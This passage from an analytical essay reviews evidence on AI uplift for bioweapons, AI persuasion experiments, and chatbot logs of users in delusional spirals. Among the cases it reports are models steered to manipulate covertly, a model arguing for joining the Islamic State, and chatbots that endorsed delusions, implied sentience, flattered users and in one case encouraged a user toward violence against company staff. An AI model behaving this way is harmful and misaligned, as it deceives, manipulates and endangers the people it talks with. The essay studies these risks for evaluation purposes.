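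Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety (a U of 5, for example) if it exists. They accept more false alarms in return. A researcher who tests five unrelated tasks at the usual 5% level has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Strict statistical corrections reduce that chance by requiring stronger evidence on every task, which makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient corrections because missing a model that gets an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than investigating a harmless one. For the same reason, they don't let researchers infer safety from a result that isn't statistically significant, and instead require them to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

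### Written plans and computer tasks

The early trials fell well short of this standard. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had 50 biology experts and 50 students do research tasks related to creating a biological threat. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither increase was significant. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, teams planned biological attacks using models that still refused some requests, which may have reduced the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the ratios from these and later trials:

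| Trial | Task | U | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (100 people) | Research on creating a biological threat | 1.15 | No |
| RAND, 2024 (15 teams) | Planning a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.5 (Claude Opus 4) | Yes |
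| | | 1.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) | No |
| | | 1.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | No |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the other. Small samples probably explain part of this gap, which is wide for a score that a company might use to decide whether to add safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial with only 8 to 10 people per group. The institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with an uplift trial, though OpenAI and Meta had tested earlier models.

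Anthropic has since run a trial with all three conditions. It reported the trial in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which it published the model's test results. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Six used only the internet, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. The model also produced five protocols by itself. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

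Protocols from people using Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 of these fatal errors and were significantly better than the internet-only group's. The model's own protocols averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little. Progress between models was uneven. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of the older Opus 4.5, though participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over an extra day.

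Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, so if the graders had counted only successes, every group would have scored zero and U would have been undefined (0 ÷ 0). The measured improvement is all partial credit, and it's hard to say how much a partly correct protocol would help an attacker. It would probably help more if the attacker had an expert friend who could fix the remaining errors. Anthropic avoids the problem by using an absolute standard, treating the result as notable if the assisted group averages fewer than 1.8 fatal errors. That standard measures how close people get to a working protocol, but not how much the model helped them get there.

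The company's June 2026 trials for Claude Mythos 5 were smaller. Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet and reported significant uplift, but with a control group of three, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, two of three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't be used to calculate U, but it suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, which matters to a developer worried about weapons. The graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but there was no control group to test that estimate.

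The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from tasks people can finish on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models from 2025, while the others had only the internet. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

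Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U was about 3.5. The paper describes this as 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds. U was higher, at 5.4, on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, where scores rose from 0.051 to 0.277 and assisted novices beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

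On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had AI. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to people using the models badly or trusting them too little. A novice who learned to defer to the model more often would then get more uplift from it, even if the model did not change.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped novices do physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab over eight weeks. The five tasks together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A random half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of summer 2025, without the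 filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That makes U 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, so the trial is fairly reassuring about a dramatic effect. But it provides little evidence about a moderate one, because the interval includes a doubling, which would double the expected harms in the simple chain of users, attempts and successes.

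The main problem was that few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The less demanding measures suggest some uplift. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and significant (p = 0.025). A strict correction for comparing four tasks would raise the p-value to 0.10, which is not significant, but under the lenient approach the result would still count as a warning. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

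Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That seems fair, although the researchers added the pooled analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

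### Why the results disagree

These models had looked like experts on written tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices who could consult o3 and its rivals all summer did no better on the trial's main measure than novices who could not.

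One reason is that a computer-based test requires only an answer, which a novice can copy from the model without understanding it. About 80% of the assisted novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a lab, a novice still has to act on the answer. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

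Much of the uplift on computer-based tasks may also come from finding information. In one of the eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the AI group lost its advantage, scoring 0.534 to the internet group's 0.582. Model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected that set, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a trial that gives everyone the key document will miss most of the uplift.

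Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. During Active Site's trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial's chat logs and lab notebooks for such errors, focusing on a planning step that participants do at a computer before any lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, and 12 of them (21%) went on to complete the task. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the hands-on success rate was 41%.

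According to the reanalysis, a good part of the failure came from the models' advice rather than the novices' lab skills. However, the true hands-on success rate for a typical novice could be lower than 41%, since people who noticed bad advice may also have been better in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

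Results for single steps can also differ from results for whole projects. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and an unassisted person has an 80% chance of getting each one right, so the chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 85%, U for a single step is 1.06, but the chance of finishing rises to about 20% and U for the project is 1.8. The opposite can also happen when one step that AI doesn't help with holds back a project in which it helps with every other step.

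The evidence is also confusing because the large trials tested older models, while the trials of new models are small. A large trial takes months to run and analyze, but a developer testing a model before release has only weeks. Active Site's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. In November, OpenAI's newest models were the GPT-6.2 series.

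Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting U for each new model from its scores on standard tests, and running human trials only when the predicted U is worryingly high. That would save time, but the gap between o3's test scores and the lab results shows that such predictions could be badly wrong. The formula would need data from many completed trials before anyone could trust it, and very few have been done.

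Meanwhile, developers make decisions without a definite number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The conclusion about known weapons is stronger than anything Active Site's trial established, but it concerns a model more than a year newer than those in the trial.

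### An assigned goal

All of these trials assign participants a task. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and most were undergraduates with no wish to harm anyone. In the simple chain, the researchers supply the intention and arrange the attempt, then measure the chance of success. This is the right way to isolate uplift, because otherwise a difference between the groups might only mean that one of them tried harder, but it also prevents U from detecting influence on what people want.

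Suppose researchers test Daniel's chatbot by recruiting former server administrators and telling all of them to wipe a practice system. Both those with the chatbot and those without it finish in an afternoon, so U is 1 and the chatbot passes the test. But the trial doesn't measure how the chatbot influenced the Daniel who ran the servers. A larger sample or a newer model wouldn't fix this, because the researchers give every participant the goal at the start.

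The trials show a few signs of influence within the assigned goal. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were more confident at every stage. They were still overconfident, since they were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. Outside a study, such confidence might increase the number of attempts. In Active Site's trial, people with AI also started a larger share of the tasks. The help may have made starting possible or made it seem less daunting, and the data can't show which.

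Paying participants also makes it hard to judge how long a real attacker would persist. Someone with a grievance might keep working for two years when a student would stop after eight weeks, or might give up within days without a wage and a room full of equipment.

### What would settle the dispute

Repeating the trial with current models could help distinguish between the two main explanations for the laboratory result, but nobody has yet published such a repeat. If a lack of hands-on skill held novices back, better advice should make little difference, and U should again be near 1. If the models' errors were a large part of the problem, U should rise, and most of the improvement should begin at the planning step, where the 2025 models gave bad advice.

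A more conclusive trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's, or easier to complete. If 6.6% of unassisted people finish, a trial needs roughly 440 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, almost six times as many as Active Site had. If a longer trial let 20% of the unassisted group finish, about 110 per group would be enough. Including a group that uses the 2025 models would also help, because it would show the newer models' marginal risk.

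Researchers also disagree about which skills to test. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic lab skills. If so, failure at Active Site's harder tasks is less reassuring than it seems, and the cell culture result matters more. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The published laboratory trials have tested them, but someone with a little training is closer to succeeding, and in OpenAI's study experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did.

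Laboratory experiments still lack an AI-alone condition. OpenAI has started to approach it in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. If automated labs could do the physical work, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less, and a trial that tested only people at benches would miss the change.

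Some uncertainty would remain even after a very good trial. Active Site supplied the lab and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and no ethical study can have people make a real weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They would accept a prediction that explains a little over a quarter of the variation. Most of the variation would still be unexplained, so uplift on a harmless task could still be a poor guide to uplift on a dangerous one.

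Developers and their critics could agree in advance on the value of U that would worry them. If they chose 2, a confidence interval entirely below 2 would be reassuring, and one entirely above 2 would be a reason for stronger safeguards. The interval from Active Site's trial runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it is consistent with either conclusion.

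## What experiments on persuasion show

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a goal and measure how well they reach it, whereas in a persuasion experiment they give the goal to the model and measure how far people's opinions or choices move. Researchers have now run persuasion experiments on more than 100,000 people, so they can test influence much as they test a capability, at least for its average effect. The size of that effect depends heavily on what they compare the model with and on whether people would have had the conversation outside a study.

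### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either read static cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model. The model had a covert goal and, under explicit steering, was also told to use manipulative cues.

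The policy group discussed a national issue. The finance group divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the health group chose between two invented supplements. Afterwards, participants could commit in principle, such as by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a small bonus to donate, back their investment strategy or try the supplement.

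A belief counted as "strengthened" if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already favored, for instance from 60 to 80. It counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint to the model's side. The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1 (no difference).

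| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Odds ratios look larger than the changes in percentages behind them. In finance, the odds ratio is 3.44, but the share of people who flipped was less than twice as high among those who faced an explicitly steered model (65%) as among those who read the cards (35%). The effects on investing and donating were smaller. In finance, about 62% of the explicitly steered group invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of the card group. In public policy, about 15% donated, compared with 12%.

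The strangest results were on health, where the model, without explicit steering, strengthened the beliefs of 50% of the people who already leaned toward its position or were neutral, while the cards strengthened those of 58%. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also presented as reviews from a focus group, which people may trust more than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

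Much of the contrast between topics comes from the cards used as a baseline. Under explicit steering, the model strengthened beliefs in 59% of the health group and 49% of the finance group. But its odds ratio is far higher in finance, because the finance cards strengthened beliefs in just 17% of their readers. Google DeepMind's conclusion that the model is least effective on health therefore partly reflects how the cards performed. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that more effective baselines could account for some of the differences between domains.

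Results also differed by country. On health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants but were more likely to commit themselves or their money. A company that tested only opinions, or only Americans, would have missed this difference.

### Manipulative cues and success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions of the model changed minds on policy about equally well, so the more frequent manipulation brought no detectable gain.

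Results also varied by cue. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change the person's mind, while those in which it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear when the person is already resisting, which would make such appeals look useless even if they helped a little.

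These data show a gap between propensity and efficacy, but it may not be general. In finance, explicit steering strengthened significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering did, and in health it both strengthened and flipped more. Manipulative cues might have worked in those two domains, but the researchers didn't count them there because they had checked the language model judge only on policy conversations. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult.

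In a test described in the appendix, the researchers didn't tell the model to persuade simulated users, only to help them reach a decision. Cues appeared in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% and 64.5% for simulated users under the two kinds of steering. The judge's own mistakes could explain a rate as low as 1.9%. The rate also comes from short policy discussions with simulated people, so it provides little evidence about Daniel's six weeks of complaints.

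### Information persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, provides the best evidence on what makes AI persuasive if manipulative cues did not account for most of the effect. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The average persuasive condition moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A combination of the most effective methods would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who started out opposed.

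The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. Models told to supply facts were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values did worse than those simply told to persuade. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

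Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, which is surprising because much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about tailored messages. But the models were given only basic information, such as the person's age, politics and stated reasons for their opinion. The experiment didn't test chatbots with far more personal information, such as one that someone has confided in every evening for months.

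Later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive reply at each turn from a small open model that can run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. An operator with an open model's weights may therefore be able to make it considerably more persuasive than it was in the developer's tests before release.

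*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real elections. People in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of their country's two leading candidates. In the American study, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of conventional advertising in the previous two presidential elections, according to Science in Poland. The Canadian effect was nearly three times as large as the American one, presumably because American voters had already heard most of the facts about Donald Trump. It fell by more than half when the model couldn't cite facts and data.

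Persuasive claims are not always true. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to concentrate on information. It apparently ran out of good facts and used worse ones. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to help, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

This makes the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation harder to apply. A person who hears 25 claims in ten minutes gets reasons but can't examine most of them. The people in these experiments could have stopped to check, but the study doesn't show how many would have wanted to.

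### Against human persuaders

The earlier example assumed that a chatbot was half as persuasive as a human recruiter. For text conversations, that assumption now seems to underestimate the chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with paid amateurs, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

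| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random amateurs | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

For an operator, this comparison is a kind of uplift trial with a human persuader as the baseline. The AI's effect was about 2.7 times an amateur's and 1.6 times a champion debater's. Neither figure accounts for the model's ability to hold many more conversations than a person can.

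The models wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over debaters they had since coached. Because the researchers imposed the limit themselves, this is stronger evidence for the role of information than a correlation. But the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so their effects can't be separated. Participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

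The effects faded over the following months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect did. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuasive conversation in spring would have little effect on an autumn election unless the model kept repeating it.

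### From opinion to action

In the simple chain, a change of opinion mostly affects intention, and someone may agree with a cause and still not act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which models persuaded participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most action. Supplying information drove the changes in opinion, as before, but there was no evidence that it drove action.

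This is a serious problem for using opinion surveys to warn of harmful behavior. A model could score low on changing people's opinions and still be good at getting them to act, or the reverse.

Models can move people to act when acting costs them little. In the 2026 contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an ordinary chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the professional canvassers raised it by 7. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so this kind of information may prompt action even if information in general does not. About four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more when asked again. Giving a few pence to a respected charity is also very different from giving away one's savings or attacking a former employer.

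### Persuasion outside a survey

In all of these studies, researchers chose the subject and paid people to talk about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get comfortable using it. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same policy.

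The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by roughly 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by roughly 21.

Few conversations contained the hidden arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of them, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily and added site features to encourage talk about the economy. Among people who did see a mention, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. Some of the effect may also have worn off before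 the final survey, but even among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the last day, the effect of seeing a mention was about 0.14 standard deviations.

Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that concealment had a similar drawback in shopping. When a model promoted sponsored products openly, with a label and an advance warning, 55.5% of people chose one, compared with 40.7% when it had to hide its intent. The label and warning lowered the rate by less than 6 points compared with a model that had no such restrictions, a difference that could be due to chance. A disclosure rule may therefore protect shoppers less than one might hope.

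Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right for a company that wants to shift opinions in secret, but it is less clear for an operator whose targets come to talk about the subject he cares about. If 5% of voters had one open conversation as effective as the one in this study, the electorate would move by about 1 point (5% of 21 points), enough to decide a close election if the conversations happened shortly before the vote.

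The field experiment is even less reassuring about users who raise the subject themselves. A chatbot can go weeks without an opening to mention basic income, and this shortage of openings protected most of the voters. It would not have protected Daniel, because he brought up his dismissal every evening.

### Counting attempts instead

Nobody can ethically test how well a model recruits people into a terrorist group, so FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measures whether a model will try. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tell a model to argue for one of 600 claims or actions, from cake being better than pie to kidnapping for ransom. A second model plays the person the first is talking to, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

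Many of the leading models of mid-2025 complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the Islamic State, and GPT-4o refused on only 10 to 40% of the plainly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused. The researchers told Google about the Gemini results, and a later version complied more than 50 percentage points less often on the extreme topics. This is a good argument for the test, because the test found a fault that a company could fix without waiting for evidence that anyone had been persuaded.

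The case for counting attempts is strongest where success is rare. Suppose a model makes a million attempts to recruit people to violence and 1 in 100,000 succeeds. That would produce ten recruits, yet an experiment of ordinary size would not detect the success rate. Halving the number of attempts would halve the number of recruits, whatever the true rate is. Kowal and colleagues add that an attempt that seems to fail may still leave doubts, or may work on someone more vulnerable than the people in a study.

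On the other hand, the test counts weak and strong attempts at persuasion equally. A model that agreed to every request but argued badly would score worse than one that agreed to half as many and argued very well. The test also measures whether a model obeys an operator who asks for harmful persuasion, so a chatbot that flatters its user into a grievance without being asked to would pass.

### Averages and rare harm

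An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 and the rest didn't move. The 2026 contest gives some idea of the spread, since 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model. This figure measures how often ordinary people change sides on an ordinary question, but not whether a few of them would follow a chatbot much further.

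Even very large experiments are too small to find those few. If researchers had followed all 76,977 participants in the 2025 study and none had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 26,000, or about 39,000 people among a billion users. This also assumes that the participants resembled those users, but they were adults who had signed up for paid surveys and talked to a model for nine minutes on average. People in a crisis are probably less likely to sign up. The experiments also gave the model a side to argue, so they can't detect the slow mutual reinforcement thought to matter in delusions and dependence.

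Researchers can't ethically test whether persuasion can make a volunteer ill or violent. King says that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible. Such studies could use harmless outcomes, follow people for months, and report how far the most affected 1% moved as well as the average. They still wouldn't show directly whether persuasion can cause severe harm.

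A developer could come closer to measuring serious harm by testing whether a safer version of a model reduces it, instead of whether a model causes it. It could release the safer version to a random half of its users some weeks early and compare the two groups. If 1 in 10,000 users of the old version came to serious harm in those weeks, the trial would need about 780,000 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting that the safer version had halved the rate. No university could recruit that many people, but the largest chatbot companies would need only a small fraction of their users.

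A company can see that a conversation has stopped, but not whether the user has recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital. To find out, it would have to link its records to users' medical records, with their consent, and the people most at risk might be the least likely to agree.

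## What is known about emotional influence in long conversations

Until a company runs such a trial, much of the evidence on serious harm comes from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. Their conversations show what chatbots write to people who are deluded or suicidal. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbots made these people ill or people who were already becoming ill spent more time with chatbots.

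### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 19 people's chat logs, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues studied the same people's logs. Some participants answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

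The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes, which are labels for things a message can do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. One participant's log contains 31% of the messages, so the main rates are averages that count each participant equally.

On average, 65% of the chatbot's messages affirmed or encouraged the user, 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, 29% endorsed a delusion, and 21% implied that the chatbot was sentient. About 15.5% of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. These rates don't measure ordinary use, because the researchers chose logs that showed delusions and had none from people who stayed well. Affirming a user in 65% of messages may also do no harm, for example when the user is planning a novel.

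After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. The logs aren't enough to determine whether this is because affection keeps people talking or because people who want to keep talking express affection.

### Labels for violence and self-harm

The study has separate labels for validating the feelings behind violence, discouraging violence, and facilitating it, with a matching set for self-harm. A remark that anyone would be furious after such treatment might count as validation, while a plan of attack would count as facilitation. Because the labels apply to single messages, an analyst can find both in one transcript and see which came first.

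The split is incomplete, however, because the facilitation codes also cover messages that suggest or encourage the act without offering any means. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot proposed that he resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. The message gave him no method, but the paper presents it as an example of encouraging or facilitating violence. To measure capability uplift and behavioral influence separately, researchers would have to divide these codes into messages that supply a method and messages that encourage the act.

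To check the labels, the researchers judged 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. They report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Code for the chatbot's message | Messages flagged | Sampled flags that people confirmed | Kappa among people | Kappa, model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates violent feelings | 912 | 3 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
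| Discourages violence | 690 | 3 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Facilitates violence | 179 | 3 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Validates self-harm feelings | 541 | 5 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Discourages self-harm | 475 | 7 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Facilitates self-harm | 106 | 3 of 10 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Across all 28 codes, the model's agreement with people (kappa 0.57) was close to people's agreement with each other (0.61), but it was much lower on several of the harm codes. People agreed well on which messages facilitated violence, so that concept seems clear enough, but the model flagged too many messages. If only three in ten of its flags are correct, about 54 of the 179 flagged messages facilitated violence, though a sample of ten messages is too small to be sure of that rate.

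This uncertainty affects the study's most alarming result. The researchers checked by hand every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. In the three messages after a suicidal one, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. After a violent one, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33%. (One passage of the paper gives the last figure as 17%, probably a mix-up with the discouragement rate.) But the researchers did not check all the chatbot's replies by hand, and only two participants wrote five or more of the violent messages. Chatbots do sometimes encourage violence, but 33% is a weak estimate of how often.

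### Replaying the conversations with newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 models on excerpts from the same collection of logs, which bears on the objection that GPT-4o is an old model. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviors. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The testers scored that reply, discarded it, and returned to the original transcript for the next turn, so a model's replies did not affect the rest of the conversation.

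The table shows the percentage of replies that displayed each behavior, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Model | Endorses delusion | Facilitates violence | Discourages violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 52.3 |
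| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 37.4 |

Comparing a new model with the original transcripts makes the new model look too good. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often in the replay. The testers selected windows where the chatbot behaved badly, and replies vary between attempts, so a second attempt by the same model would look better on average. The replay also left out any memory of earlier conversations that the original chatbot may have had. GPT-4o's replayed score is therefore the fairer baseline.

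By that standard, GPT-5.4 is a large improvement over GPT-4o on both channels. Endorsement of delusions fell from 36.7% to 1.2%, and facilitation of violence fell from 9.3% to 0.7%. The milder kinds of influence fell less. GPT-5.4 still affirmed the user in 62% of replies in the windows chosen for affirmation, compared with 89% for GPT-4o, and expressed romantic interest in 21% of replies in the romantic windows, compared with 50%. The evidence on facilitation is more limited, because the windows for facilitating violence came from only four people. For the two facilitation codes together, GPT-5.4's advantage was 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 15.2.

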